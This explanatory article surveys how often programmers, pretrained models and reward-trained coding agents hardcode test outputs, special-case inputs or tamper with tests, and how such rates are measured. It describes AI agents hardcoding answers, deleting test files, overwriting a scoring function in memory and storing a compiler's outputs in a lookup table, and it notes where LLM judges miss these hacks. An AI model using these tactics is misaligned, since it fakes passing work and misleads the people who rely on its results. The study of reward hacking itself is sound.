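# Hardcoded test outputs and special-cased code: how common they are among programmers, pretrained models and models trained on coding rewards

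## What does it mean to hardcode a test output?

Hardcoding a test output means writing the answer a test expects into a program instead of having the program compute it. A function meant to recognise prime numbers can pass a test on the number 7 with a line that returns True when the input is 7, but that line does nothing for 11. Contest entrants, students, professional programmers and language models all sometimes write code like this. Related shortcuts leave the program wrong and interfere with the test, by skipping it, deleting it or changing the software that runs it.

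### Tests, judges and rewards

A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The Python documentation's *unittest* page describes a test case as the smallest unit of testing, which checks for a specific response to particular inputs. In Python, the check is often an assertion, a line such as `assert is_prime(7) == True` that halts with an error if the comparison fails. Tests cover only a sample of the inputs a program may receive, so an incorrect program can pass them. This is a *false pass*, whether it results from an honest mistake or a trick.

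The programmer or model can read the *visible tests*, while the examiner keeps back *hidden tests* to check whether the program works on inputs its author never saw. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for studying these shortcuts, gives a coding model a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. A random 30% of the cases, ten at most, are held back, and the model is not told that they exist. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the hidden tests differ in kind from the visible ones. The visible tests for a database exercise check each command alone, and the hidden tests combine several commands in one query, which the written specification already requires the program to support.

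An online judge compiles the source code that contestants upload, runs it on a prepared set of cases and computes a score. According to *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017), the judge verifies for each case that the program ran without errors, stayed within its time and memory limits, and produced output that obeys the rules in the problem statement. None of these checks covers how the program arrived at its output. An autograder does much the same job for coursework. The International Collegiate Programming Contest treats a solution as right or wrong, while the International Olympiad in Informatics, for secondary school pupils, awards partial marks, which gives contestants a good reason to submit a method they know is incomplete. The survey cites work by Forišek, who found problems from both contests on which generally incorrect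 algorithms still score very well.

A *pretrained model*, or base model, has learned only to predict the next piece of text. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) trained theirs on 2.97 billion documents of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. About 13.8 million of these came from sites that mix code with prose, such as tutorials and question-and-answer pages. To get a program, the researchers wrote a prompt containing a task description and three assertions, and the model continued the text. Pretraining does not reward a model for writing programs that pass tests.

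*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning procedure. The model writes a group of attempts at the same task, a reward function scores each attempt independently, and the training algorithm uses the scores to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the reward function can run unit tests. A *reward-trained model* is one that has had this kind of training, with passing tests as a source of reward. If a hardcoded answer passes, training strengthens it just as it would a real solution, because the calculation uses only the score.

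### One task, five programs

Austin and colleagues used a task that asks for a function to decide whether a number is a Woodall number. Woodall numbers have the form k·2^k − 1 for a positive whole number k, so the first seven are 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and 895. The prompt includes three assertions, which require True for 383 and False for 254 and 200. Suppose an examiner also has four hidden tests, on 1 and 895, which are Woodall numbers, and on 15 and 100, which are not. Five programmers might submit the following.

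```python
# General solution
def is_woodall(n):
    k = 1
    while k * 2**k - 1 < n:
        k += 1
    return k * 2**k - 1 == n

# Honest bug: the same function, except that it starts with k = 2

# Heuristic
def is_woodall(n):
    return (n + 1) % 8 == 0

# Hardcoded output
def is_woodall(n):
    return n == 383

# Deleted test: the programmer also removes the assertion about 383
def is_woodall(n):
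    return False
```

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| General solution | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Honest bug | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 (wrong on 1) |
| Heuristic | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 (wrong on 1 and 15) |
| Hardcoded output | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 (wrong on 1 and 895) |
| Deleted test | 2 of the 2 that remain | 2 of 4 (wrong on 1 and 895) |

The programmer who wrote the bug meant to cover every number but forgot the smallest. The heuristic relies on the fact that adding one to any Woodall number after the first gives a multiple of 8. Many other numbers, such as 15, share that property, and the programmer has reason to know it. The hardcoded program does the same thing as a function that one of Austin and colleagues' models produced, which returns True for 383 and False for everything else.

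All five get a perfect score on the visible tests. Only the general solution stands out on the hidden tests, where the scores don't separate the other four well. The heuristic, the hardcoded answer and the deleted test each get two out of four, because a function that nearly always returns False is right on half of these tests. To tell them apart, someone has to read the code or the edits to the test file.

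A failure on hidden tests is therefore weak evidence of a trick. Another task from Austin and colleagues was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution they sampled from their best model removed all the occurrences instead, and all of these solutions passed because no test string contained the character more than twice. That looks like an ordinary misunderstanding that the tests missed. In one of the database programs that Zhao and colleagues examined, each command worked alone but the parts could not share information, so the program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. They say the agent was not deliberately cheating there, although they call the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap".

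### What each shortcut attacks

The behaviours are easier to tell apart when sorted by what they target, which can be the answer, the input, the check, or the software that runs the checks.

A *hardcoded output* is an expected test answer that a program returns instead of computing it. The answer may be written into the program or read from the test file. Deshpande and colleagues' version is a function that amounts to a lookup table over the visible test inputs. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes a variant in which the model copies the answer from a worked example in the problem statement without opening a test file. The same study does not count reading the tests alone as an offence, which seems right, since programmers often read tests to find out what a function should do.

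*Special-casing* means writing code that recognises particular tested inputs and treats them differently, with no basis in the problem. It usually occurs together with hardcoding, as in `n == 383`, but a function that ignores its input and always returns one expected answer hardcodes without special-casing anything. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests so that they contradict the task description. In their example, a test requires that 7 not be prime, and a model satisfies it by adding a line that returns False for 7. A program can also special-case on something other than the input's value. Zhong and colleagues found programs that count how often a function has run and change the answer based on the count, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists branches on file paths and on the names of test data.

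Other shortcuts leave the program's answer wrong and stop the check from catching it. *Check suppression* means skipping, deleting, weakening or ignoring a failing test, warning or error instead of fixing its cause. Deshpande and colleagues give the examples of replacing a meaningful assertion with `assert True` and wrapping a test in code that catches the failure and discards it. *Test tampering* means changing the tests, or the code that runs them, so that a wrong program is accepted. The two overlap, and deleting the assertion about 383 is both. Suppression also includes silencing a compiler warning when no one is grading the code, while tampering can extend to the code that runs the tests.

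The test runner, or harness, controls which tests run and what counts as a failure. *The Verification Horizon* separates changes to assertions and expected outputs from changes to configuration, time limits or test selection. *FrogNano* (2026), an account of training a small coding model, has a similar category for harness tampering, such as adding a startup file that changes how assertions behave. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also includes attempts to stop the evaluation by crashing it or exhausting its memory.

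Some tricks don't fit neatly into one of these categories. Zhong and colleagues describe programs that return an object instead of a number, with a custom equality rule that makes any comparison with it return True. The test file is unchanged and the harness runs normally, but the check is meaningless. This trick probably counts as an attack on the check, even though all of its code is in the solution.

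Studies disagree more about *heuristic solutions*, which are partial methods that work on many tested inputs but whose author has reason to know they are not general. Gabor and colleagues distinguish them from reward hacking and allow that a heuristic might be a reasonable best effort. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* counts a partial solution that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones as special-casing, so the two studies would classify the divisible-by-eight program differently.

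*Reward hacking* means earning a reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A contestant who hardcodes answers for points is reward hacking, and so is a reward-trained model that does it for a training score. The pretrained model that wrote the 383 program also hardcoded an output, but it had no reward to earn, so a model can hardcode outputs before it is trained on any reward.

### Constants that belong in a program

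Sound programs contain many constants and special cases. A constant or special case is illegitimate when it both does not follow from the problem and appears in a program that its author presents as a solution. These two conditions decide most borderline cases.

A recursive factorial function computes each value from the one before it and needs a base case, so it returns 1 for an input of 0. A test may well check that input, but the constant is fine because it comes from the definition of the factorial and would be there without the test.

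Whether a lookup table is legitimate depends on which inputs it covers. Only 58 Woodall numbers fit in an unsigned 64-bit integer. If the task limits inputs to that range, a program that stores all 58 and searches the list is correct and quick, and it will pass any fair hidden test. A table that stores only 383 was built from the tests. Contestants use the same idea when they run a slow but correct program at home, save its answers for every input the problem allows, and submit the saved table. The answers follow from the problem, and the contestant has only computed them in advance, though doing so may still break a contest's rules. Gabor and colleagues told the language models that review submissions that returning precomputed answers may be a valid optimisation.

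Gabor and colleagues also had to classify a program that compares its result with a list of known values and, when it finds a match, prints the exact string of digits that the test requires. This meets the literal definition of special-casing. But the program computes the right number first, and they did not count it as reward hacking. The fault lies mostly with the tests, which required a different number of decimal places from case to case for no reason given in the problem.

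In test-driven development, programmers write each test before the code that satisfies it, and they routinely return constants to make tests pass. Kent Beck's *Test-Driven Development* describes the cycle as red, green, refactor: write a test that fails, make it pass quickly by whatever means, then clean up. One way to make the test pass is "Fake It ('Til You Make It)", which the chapter on *Green Bar Patterns* describes as returning a constant and then gradually turning it into an expression. A blog post, *TDD* (2009), does this with the factorial. The test expects 120 for an input of 5, so the first version of the function returns 120 for every input.

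Beck also shows how adding a test can force the programmer to replace a hardcoded result. In his example, a function that should compare two sums of money always returns true, which passes a test that $5 equals $5. The function fails a new test that $5 does not equal $6, so the programmer writes the real comparison. Beck calls this triangulation and says he uses it only when he is unsure how to proceed.

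`return 120` is a hardcoded output, but it is excusable as long as nobody has offered it as a factorial function. If the programmer stops there and ships it, that excuse no longer applies. This makes hardcoded outputs difficult to count, because a copy of a repository made in the middle of the cycle can contain fakes that programmers meant to replace within the hour, and their intention may not be clear from the code alone. Submissions to a judge are easier to classify, because uploading a program to be marked presents it as a solution, even if the programmer admits in a comment that it isn't one. Where the contest gives partial marks, submitting a program is a weaker claim that it solves the problem.

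Edits to tests need the same care. Python's standard testing framework has supported skipping tests and marking expected failures since version 3.1, according to the Python documentation. A test that only makes sense on Windows, for example, should be skipped on a Mac. Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its program had already passed. They interpreted this as misplaced tidying and classed it as undesirable, but not as reward hacking. They also say that rewriting a faulty test so that it accepts every correct answer could be benign or even desirable.

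### Why the frequency matters

A pretrained model imitates the text it learned from. If that text contains hardcoded answers and silenced tests, some of the model's programs will too, so it is natural to compare the model's rate with that of human programmers. Tutorials on "Fake It" print a test right beside the constant that satisfies it, and Austin and colleagues' training data included tutorials. Austin and colleagues do not trace the Woodall program to any such page, so the connection is only plausible.

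Any process that generates many programs and keeps those that pass a check can end up keeping a shortcut, even if it rarely generates one. Gabor and colleagues retell the story of GenProg, a program that evolves repairs to other programs by trial and error. Given the job of sorting a list, it returned an empty one, because the check tested only whether the output was in order.

Zhao and colleagues observed hardcoding in a task to write a C compiler. A search procedure had OpenAI's coding agent Codex produce successive versions and favoured those with the best scores on the visible tests. One version, a genuine 7,900-line compiler, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For a later version, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The search selected this version over the genuine compiler because it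 passed 97% of the visible tests, though it passed none of the hidden ones.

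## How is the rate measured?

The lookup-table compiler was easy to catch because it failed every hidden test, but few cases are that clear. To measure how often programmers or models hardcode outputs, researchers have to define what counts as hardcoding, find the cases among hundreds of other programs, and choose what to divide the count by. Each choice can change the measured rate severalfold.

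### The EvilGenie benchmark

Gabor and colleagues took 154 problems from the hardest tier of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. They gave each problem to three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and could read, edit and run every file in its folder, so it could copy the expected answers or rewrite the test script.

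Nine of the problems have defective tests, which reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. Gabor and colleagues call these problems ambiguous. One of them asks for a pair of numbers (A, M) with a certain property. When the input is 1, any pair (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1), so an agent can hardly pass without copying that answer. The results below come from the version revised in May 2026 and are given separately for these nine problems.

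| Outcome | Codex, 145 sound problems | Claude Code, 145 sound | Gemini CLI, 145 sound | Codex, 9 ambiguous | Claude Code, 9 ambiguous | Gemini CLI, 9 ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hardcoded test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
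| Modified test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleted test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Code hardcoded answers on 2.1% of the sound problems and wrote heuristics on 20.7%. One heuristic searches exhaustively on small inputs and returns 0 on large ones, since 0 is usually right. For the same 145 programs, the measured rate is 2.1% if only hardcoding counts and 22.8% if heuristics count too.

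On the ambiguous problems, the hardcoding rate rises to between 22% and 44%. Programs without hardcoded answers often can't pass these tests, which probably explains most of the increase. The agents may also hardcode more often when the expected answer is correct. Gabor and colleagues point out that in ImpossibleBench, where the expected answer is wrong, GPT-5 cheated on roughly 0% of the contest problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5%.

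### Hidden tests

A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one may have been fitted to the visible tests. Fourteen of the agents' programs had this pattern. On review, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest errors (three were too slow and one missed an edge case). Five of the seven hacks came from the ambiguous problems. On the 145 sound problems, nine programs had the pattern, and only two of them were hacks. The honest programs each failed one hidden test, so requiring two failures would have excluded them all, though it might have excluded some hacks too.

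Hidden tests also miss many heuristic and hardcoded programs. Claude Code wrote 30 heuristics on the sound problems, and only three of them passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Another 24 failed even the visible tests, so comparing the two results did not expose them. The remaining three passed everything, because the hidden cases were a random sample from the same test suite and had the same gaps. Two of Claude Code's three hardcoded programs also failed visible tests, since it had hardcoded only a few of the cases. A study that looks only at programs with a perfect visible score will miss these failed attempts to cheat.

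The combined-feature tests of Zhao and colleagues are harder to pass by luck, but an unfinished program can still produce a large "reward hacking gap". When the researchers inspected programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits and many systems whose parts worked only in isolation. Weaker models had larger gaps, and the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. I would expect both patterns if the gap mostly measured how hard it is to build a large program properly. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, do not treat a visible pass combined with a hidden failure as sufficient evidence of hacking.

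### Edits to the test files

Comparing the test files before and after a run is easy, but it shows only whether they changed, not whether the change mattered. On EvilGenie's sound problems, this check caught only Gemini CLI, which made five deletions after the program had passed and one edit to the test script. Gabor and colleagues counted the edit as reward hacking because it removed the time limit, although the submitted program was correct and also passed the original script. Codex and Claude Code did most of the hardcoding but never touched the test files, so the check missed it.

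A program can also interfere with a check while the check is running. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the scoring function in memory with one that always reported success. In another run, o3's program searched the running process for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. Comparing the files on disk would not reveal the interference in either case.

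### Language models as judges

EvilGenie's judge is a language model that receives the problem statement and the final program, then labels the program as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. Gabor and colleagues tried seven models as the judge on the 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. GPT-5 made one, labelling a legitimate program a heuristic because the program contained an adjustable parameter. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases.

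GPT-5 made four more errors on the ambiguous problems. Its two misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The coding agent had added special logic to produce the wrong answer that the test required. The judge never saw the tests, so the logic could have looked like an ordinary mistake.

I doubt this accuracy carries over to other settings. The data contain only about a dozen hacks, and contest programs are short. Zhong and colleagues found that two Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on tasks in large codebases. One judge accepted an agent's claim that it was preserving "backward compatibility", although the change contradicted the task.

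Deshpande and colleagues built a harder test from 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, 249 of them free of hacks. They had Claude write the sessions so that the hacks would be difficult to notice, and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Both misses and false alarms lower an F1 score. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed a large share of the hacks. Judges often let a hack pass if the user in the session had accepted it. The three best judges agreed with each other about 91% of the time, so agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right.

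A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it receives. In *BenchShield* (2026), a judge received the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, but no record of what had determined the score. It was right 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the hacks and flagging 62.5% of the legitimate runs. Besides a transcript of what the agent tried, a judge needs evidence of whether the attempt affected the score.

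Some studies first screen runs with a method that takes less compute than the judge. *FrogNano* uses simple rules to pick out suspicious runs and tells the judge that most of these are false positives. This should reduce false accusations, but the judge never reviews a hack that the rules miss.

### Human review

Studies score their detectors against human review, but the reviewers rarely read everything. Gabor and colleagues had reviewers examine 27 flagged cases and spot-check some of the others. They report that GPT-5 missed no hacks on sound problems, but this covers only hacks that another detector or a spot check had found. A hack that escaped every method would count as a legitimate program, so they describe their rates as lower bounds.

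METR compared two ways of choosing runs for people to read. One picked out suspiciously high scores, and the other used a language model to read the transcripts. On the same set of runs, the score check found three hacks and the language model found four. Two of these were the same, so together they found five. If the methods were independent, the standard capture-recapture formula would put the total at 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. That estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, but METR also thinks that its counts may be serious underestimates.

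Reviewers can read the same code and disagree about whether it is cheating. On one METR task, the agent often assumed that the answers to some contest problems were available and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledges that it may not really be cheating.

Requiring that the model knew what it was doing is another source of disagreement. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, includes 681 runs that two judges both labelled as reward hacking. In 42.7% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut in writing and presented it as a successful strategy. Under a looser standard, 92.4% showed at least some sign of awareness.

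### Tasks built to expose a shortcut

Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks avoid most of this argument, because a program can pass only by departing from the specification. The tasks still don't detect models that try to cheat and fail, and they count correcting a faulty test as cheating, which Gabor and colleagues would sometimes excuse. The cheating rate on impossible tasks may also be a poor guide to the rate on solvable ones. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a post from the team behind the code optimisation benchmark GSO, argues that models also exploit the tests on realistic problems that are difficult but solvable.

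*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants a known shortcut in an otherwise ordinary environment so that software can record whether the model uses it. This method doesn't need a judge, but the software checks only for planted shortcuts.

Researchers can also rename the objects in a task and check whether the answer still works. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) does this with logic puzzles about trains. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model could answer with the rule that trains with red cars go east, or just list train0 as eastbound and train1 as westbound. Both answers fit the examples, but only the rule still works after the researchers rename the trains t1 and t2.

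The method works only when names can be changed without changing the problem. It would work on code that recognises a test by its filename, but not on the Woodall program that returns True for 383, because replacing 383 with another number would change the problem.

### One data set, several rates

The choice of denominator can affect the measured rate as much as the choice of detection method. The table below uses Claude Code's results on EvilGenie, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

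| What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded programs | 145 sound problems | 3, or 2.1% |
| Hardcoded programs | All 154 problems | 6, or 3.9% |
| Hardcoded programs | 84 sound problems without a legitimate, correct solution | 3, or 3.6% |
| Hardcoded programs that passed the visible tests | 70 programs that passed the visible tests | 1, or 1.4% |
| Programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one | 145 sound problems | 6, or 4.1% |
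| Programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one | 70 programs that passed the visible tests | 6, or 8.6% |

Khalifa and colleagues prefer to calculate the hacking rate only among programs that pass the visible tests. Otherwise, they argue, a model too weak to pass any test would have a hacking rate of zero and look trustworthy. That is a good reason, but this method also excludes failed attempts to cheat, including two of Claude Code's three hardcoded programs. It is therefore better suited to studying how models earn their scores than how often they try to cheat.

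The denominator of a published rate isn't always clear. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests on 5% of a set of coding tasks, but Gabor and colleagues could not tell whether this was a share of all the tests or only of those where the program had passed the visible tests. Their own figures are 4.2% for the first measure and 8.7% for the second, so Anthropic's figure is either a little higher than theirs or much lower. Their figures differ slightly from those in the table, probably because of rounding.

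The rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or problems. The three agents made 435 attempts at the 145 sound problems and hardcoded in four of them (0.9%). Claude Code hardcoded on three different problems, and Codex hardcoded on one, which may have been among those three. So three or four of the 145 problems (2.1% to 2.8%) were hardcoded by at least one agent. This share can rise but not fall as more agents or attempts are added.

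Researchers can also measure the rate per submission, because one attempt at a problem can include several. Zhong and colleagues allow up to ten submissions per run, with feedback on the failed tests. If a model submits nine honest solutions and then a hardcoded one in every run, its cheating rate is 100% per run and 10% per submission.

### How little a zero proves

Gemini CLI hardcoded nothing on the 145 sound problems. If its true rate of hardcoding were p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

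For Gemini CLI the limit is 3/145, or 2.1%, the same as Claude Code's observed rate. Finding no cases for Gemini CLI therefore doesn't rule out that the two agents hardcode equally often. Claude Code's true rate is also uncertain, since three cases in 145 are consistent with a rate from about 0.4% to 6%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the rule for samples larger than 30. The exact formula is better for nine problems. None of the three agents modified the tests in nine tries at ambiguous problems, but by this formula an agent might still do so up to 28% of the time. Codex hardcoded four answers in nine, which is consistent with any true rate from about 14% to 79%, so the ranking of the agents on those problems means very little.

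The medical guide also includes a question about how thorough the search for events was. If a detector catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n, and a detection rate near half is realistic for language model judges on large codebases. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated runs on one problem are not independent evidence about other problems. METR found a task on which o3 cheated in every run, although o3's cheating rate across a wider set of tasks was 0.7%.

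### What must match before two rates can be compared

Besides the definition and the detector, two rates need to match in opportunity, difficulty, instructions, incentive and denominator.

Opportunity means what the programmer or model can see and change. METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common in one set of tasks as in another. It suggests this may be mainly because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the first set. Those tasks may also have been harder, and o3 worked with different supporting software, so the effect of visibility alone is unknown.

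Difficulty matters because an agent that solves a problem has little reason to fake the answer. Claude Code hardcoded three times as often as Codex on the sound problems, but it also left 84 of them without a legitimate, correct solution, against 33 for Codex. As a share of those unsolved problems, the rates are 3.6% and 3.0%, a small difference based on only four programs. Difficulty also affects comparisons over time. Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models with identical supporting software and found that Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less than its older ones, but they can't rule out that the newer models would hack as often on harder problems.

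The wording of the instructions can have a large effect on the rate or almost none. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from over 85% to 1%, largely by telling it to stop and report faulty tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that when METR tested o3 on a different task, the rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the increase was from 16 cases to 19 and could easily be due to chance.

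Incentives are the hardest to match between people and models. METR paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and it knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. Models are not paid, although their training may have rewarded high scores on similar tasks. The people also had an easier way to cheat, by starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing that.

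## How often do people special-case tests when a judge, a grader or a benchmark scores them?

Studies of contest programs count incorrect programs but don't record why they are incorrect, so nobody knows how often contestants special-case tests on purpose. The closest to a direct count comes from two university courses, where a lecturer found hardcoded outputs in 66 of 3,344 submissions but did not inspect most of the submissions. For commercial benchmarks, there are well-documented cases, including one that affected thousands of published results, but no estimate of how common they are.

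### What a contestant can hardcode

Contestants usually get about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem statement includes at least one example test, and the rest are hidden. Contestants learn whether a program passed all the hidden tests, but not necessarily why it failed, and wrong submissions incur penalties (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*).

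Hardcoding the answers to the example tests gains nothing, because the program will fail the hidden tests. But if every hidden test expects YES, a program that always prints YES will pass. To rule this out, Li and colleagues kept a problem in their evaluation sets only if its tests included at least two different correct outputs.

After a contest, Codeforces, a large contest site, shows the hidden tests on its results pages, though it truncates any longer than about 400 characters. Someone practising on an old problem could copy the answers from there, but not during the contest.

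Codeforces also lets contestants attack each other's programs, which it calls hacking. A contestant picks a rival's program that has passed the tests so far and proposes an input meant to make it fail. The attacker gains points if the program fails and loses points if it doesn't. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects records of 1,002,339 hacking attempts from 1,647 contests. Of these, 393,382 (39%) succeeded, although the paper gives the share as 42.1%. According to the paper's breakdown, about three quarters of the successful hacks produced a wrong answer, and most of the others made the program exceed its time limit.

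The 39% covers only programs that someone attacked, and attackers choose programs that look weak because they lose points for a failed hack. It is therefore not the share of all accepted programs that were wrong. Still, hacking probably discourages hardcoding, because attackers can easily recognise a list of stored answers in the code and defeat it with a new input.

### How many accepted programs are wrong?

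Hort and Moonen describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues ran extra, randomly generated tests on 541,552 accepted programs from AtCoder, another contest site. The programs covered 939 problems, and the tests revealed wrong programs on 43.1% of them.

That figure is the share of problems with at least one wrong accepted program. Each problem had an average of 577 accepted programs, so the share of programs that were wrong is probably much smaller. The researchers later released 3,043 of the wrong programs, or 0.56% of all accepted programs. The true share must be at least that and could be higher, because the release was only a subset and random tests miss some bugs.

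Li and colleagues measured false passes in collections of problems that researchers use to train and test models. From each collection, they took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had solved and read one accepted program per problem. The intervals in the table are based on this sample size.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
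| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 45–74% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | 18–45% |
| CodeContests, before improvements | 12.4 | 62% | 47–75% |
| CodeContests, with tests added and poorly tested problems removed | 203.7 | 4% | 0.5–14% |

These figures are little evidence of how human contestants behave, because a model wrote all the programs. For CodeContests, it had a million tries at each problem. The tests were also weaker than a real judge's, since Li and colleagues could not obtain the long tests that Codeforces truncates.

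In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested programs that contestants had submitted for 1,000 problems with standard judging. Of the wrong programs, 23.7% passed the CodeContests tests and 14.3% passed a later set, CodeContests+. Shi and colleagues then had a language model study individual programs and write inputs to break them, as a Codeforces hacker would. With these inputs added, only 3.7% of the wrong programs passed.

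Li and colleagues' percentages are shares of accepted programs, while these are shares of wrong programs, and the two can differ enormously. Suppose there are r wrong submissions for every correct one, and the tests accept a share a of the wrong programs and a share c of the correct ones. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is then

ra / (ra + c).

The CodeContests+ tests accept 14.3% of wrong programs and 96% of correct ones. If contestants submit one wrong program for every correct one, 13% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model submits ten wrong programs for every correct one, 60% of the programs accepted by the same tests are wrong. A higher rate of false passes among a model's accepted programs may therefore mean only that the model is worse at programming.

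A low rate of false passes can also mislead, because tests that reject every program never produce one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked test suites against 1.72 million submissions, labelled correct or incorrect, to 10,166 problems. They found that only 67.1% of the generated tests in CodeContests followed the input rules of their problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. Shi and colleagues removed invalid tests before measuring, so this problem should not affect their figures much.

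Papers also use opposite names for the same error. Li and colleagues call a false pass a "false positive" because they treat passing as the positive result. Hort and Moonen call it a "false negative" because the test misses a bug. Shi and colleagues report a "true negative rate", the share of wrong programs that the tests reject.

### False passes as a ceiling

A contestant who gets past a judge by special-casing the tests has produced a false pass, meaning a wrong program that the judge accepted. Successful special-casing therefore can't be more common than false passes, and it is probably much rarer, since most false passes look like unintentional bugs.

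Shi and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of this ceiling. A program that passed the original judge by using stored answers would be labelled correct, but it would fail on almost any new input. The strongest of the newer tests rejected 4.1% of the programs labelled correct, so hardcoding should account for no more than about 4% of accepted submissions on these problems. Shi and colleagues attribute these rejections to hidden bugs that the earlier tests missed. The estimate excludes programs that store answers for every allowed input, because those programs are correct.

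The upper bound doesn't cover failed attempts. If a contestant runs out of ideas and prints the example answers, and the judge rejects the program, it counts as a wrong submission. In the CodeContests training data, 73% of the C++ programs are wrong, and researchers have had little reason to sort these by motive.

Some programs compare long strings by computing a short number, or hash, from each and treating the strings as equal if the hashes match. This almost always works on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who knows the formula can construct two different strings with the same hash. Shi and colleagues built a tool for this attack. It applied to about 0.4% of the submissions they targeted and broke all of those. Many contestants know about this weakness and accept the risk, so these programs arguably fit the definition of a heuristic solution, but they don't involve hardcoding.

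No one seems to have directly counted the contest submissions that print known answers. Researchers could do so with CodeContests, which contains roughly 12 million human submissions and many of the tests. A script could search for programs that compare the input with a value from a test and then print that test's answer. It would have to ignore answers such as 0 and YES, which appear in programs for many reasons. Running the remaining programs on new inputs would filter out complete lookup tables, and people could read a sample of the rest.

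A smaller study could start with the 4.1% of accepted programs that fail the stronger tests. If reviewers read a random sample of 300 and found no hardcoding, then by the rule of three, hardcoded programs would make up less than 1% of that group, or about 0.04% of all accepted programs. Shi and colleagues point out that Codeforces forbids bulk scraping, so researchers would need to use data that has already been released.

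### Students who can see the answers

University autograders often show students the input and expected output of each failed test to help them understand their mistakes, but this is also enough information to hardcode the answer.

In *Smart Like a Fox*, Kratzke studied two first-semester Java courses with 192 students at Lübeck University of Applied Sciences in the winter of 2018–19. The autograder stored every version of each submission. Neither the students nor their advisers knew that Kratzke was looking for cheating, and students who cheated faced no consequences.

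One exercise was to count how often a character occurs in a string, ignoring case. Kratzke's example of a hardcoded solution returns 1 if the character is "a" and the string is "Abc". It has a similar line for each of the other tests and returns 42 for everything else.

Each week, Kratzke inspected ten random submissions and others that looked suspicious. Submissions looked suspicious if they had an unusually large number of versions or test runs, jumped from low scores to full marks, contained many conditions and return statements, or used commands that had no obvious place in a solution. The paper gives a total of 570 inspected submissions, although its weekly figures add up to 606.

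| What the student did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Hardcoded the tested inputs and outputs | 66 |
| Evaded the intended problem | 31 |
| Called the grader's own reference solution | 6 |
| Printed a grade for the autograder to read | 2 |

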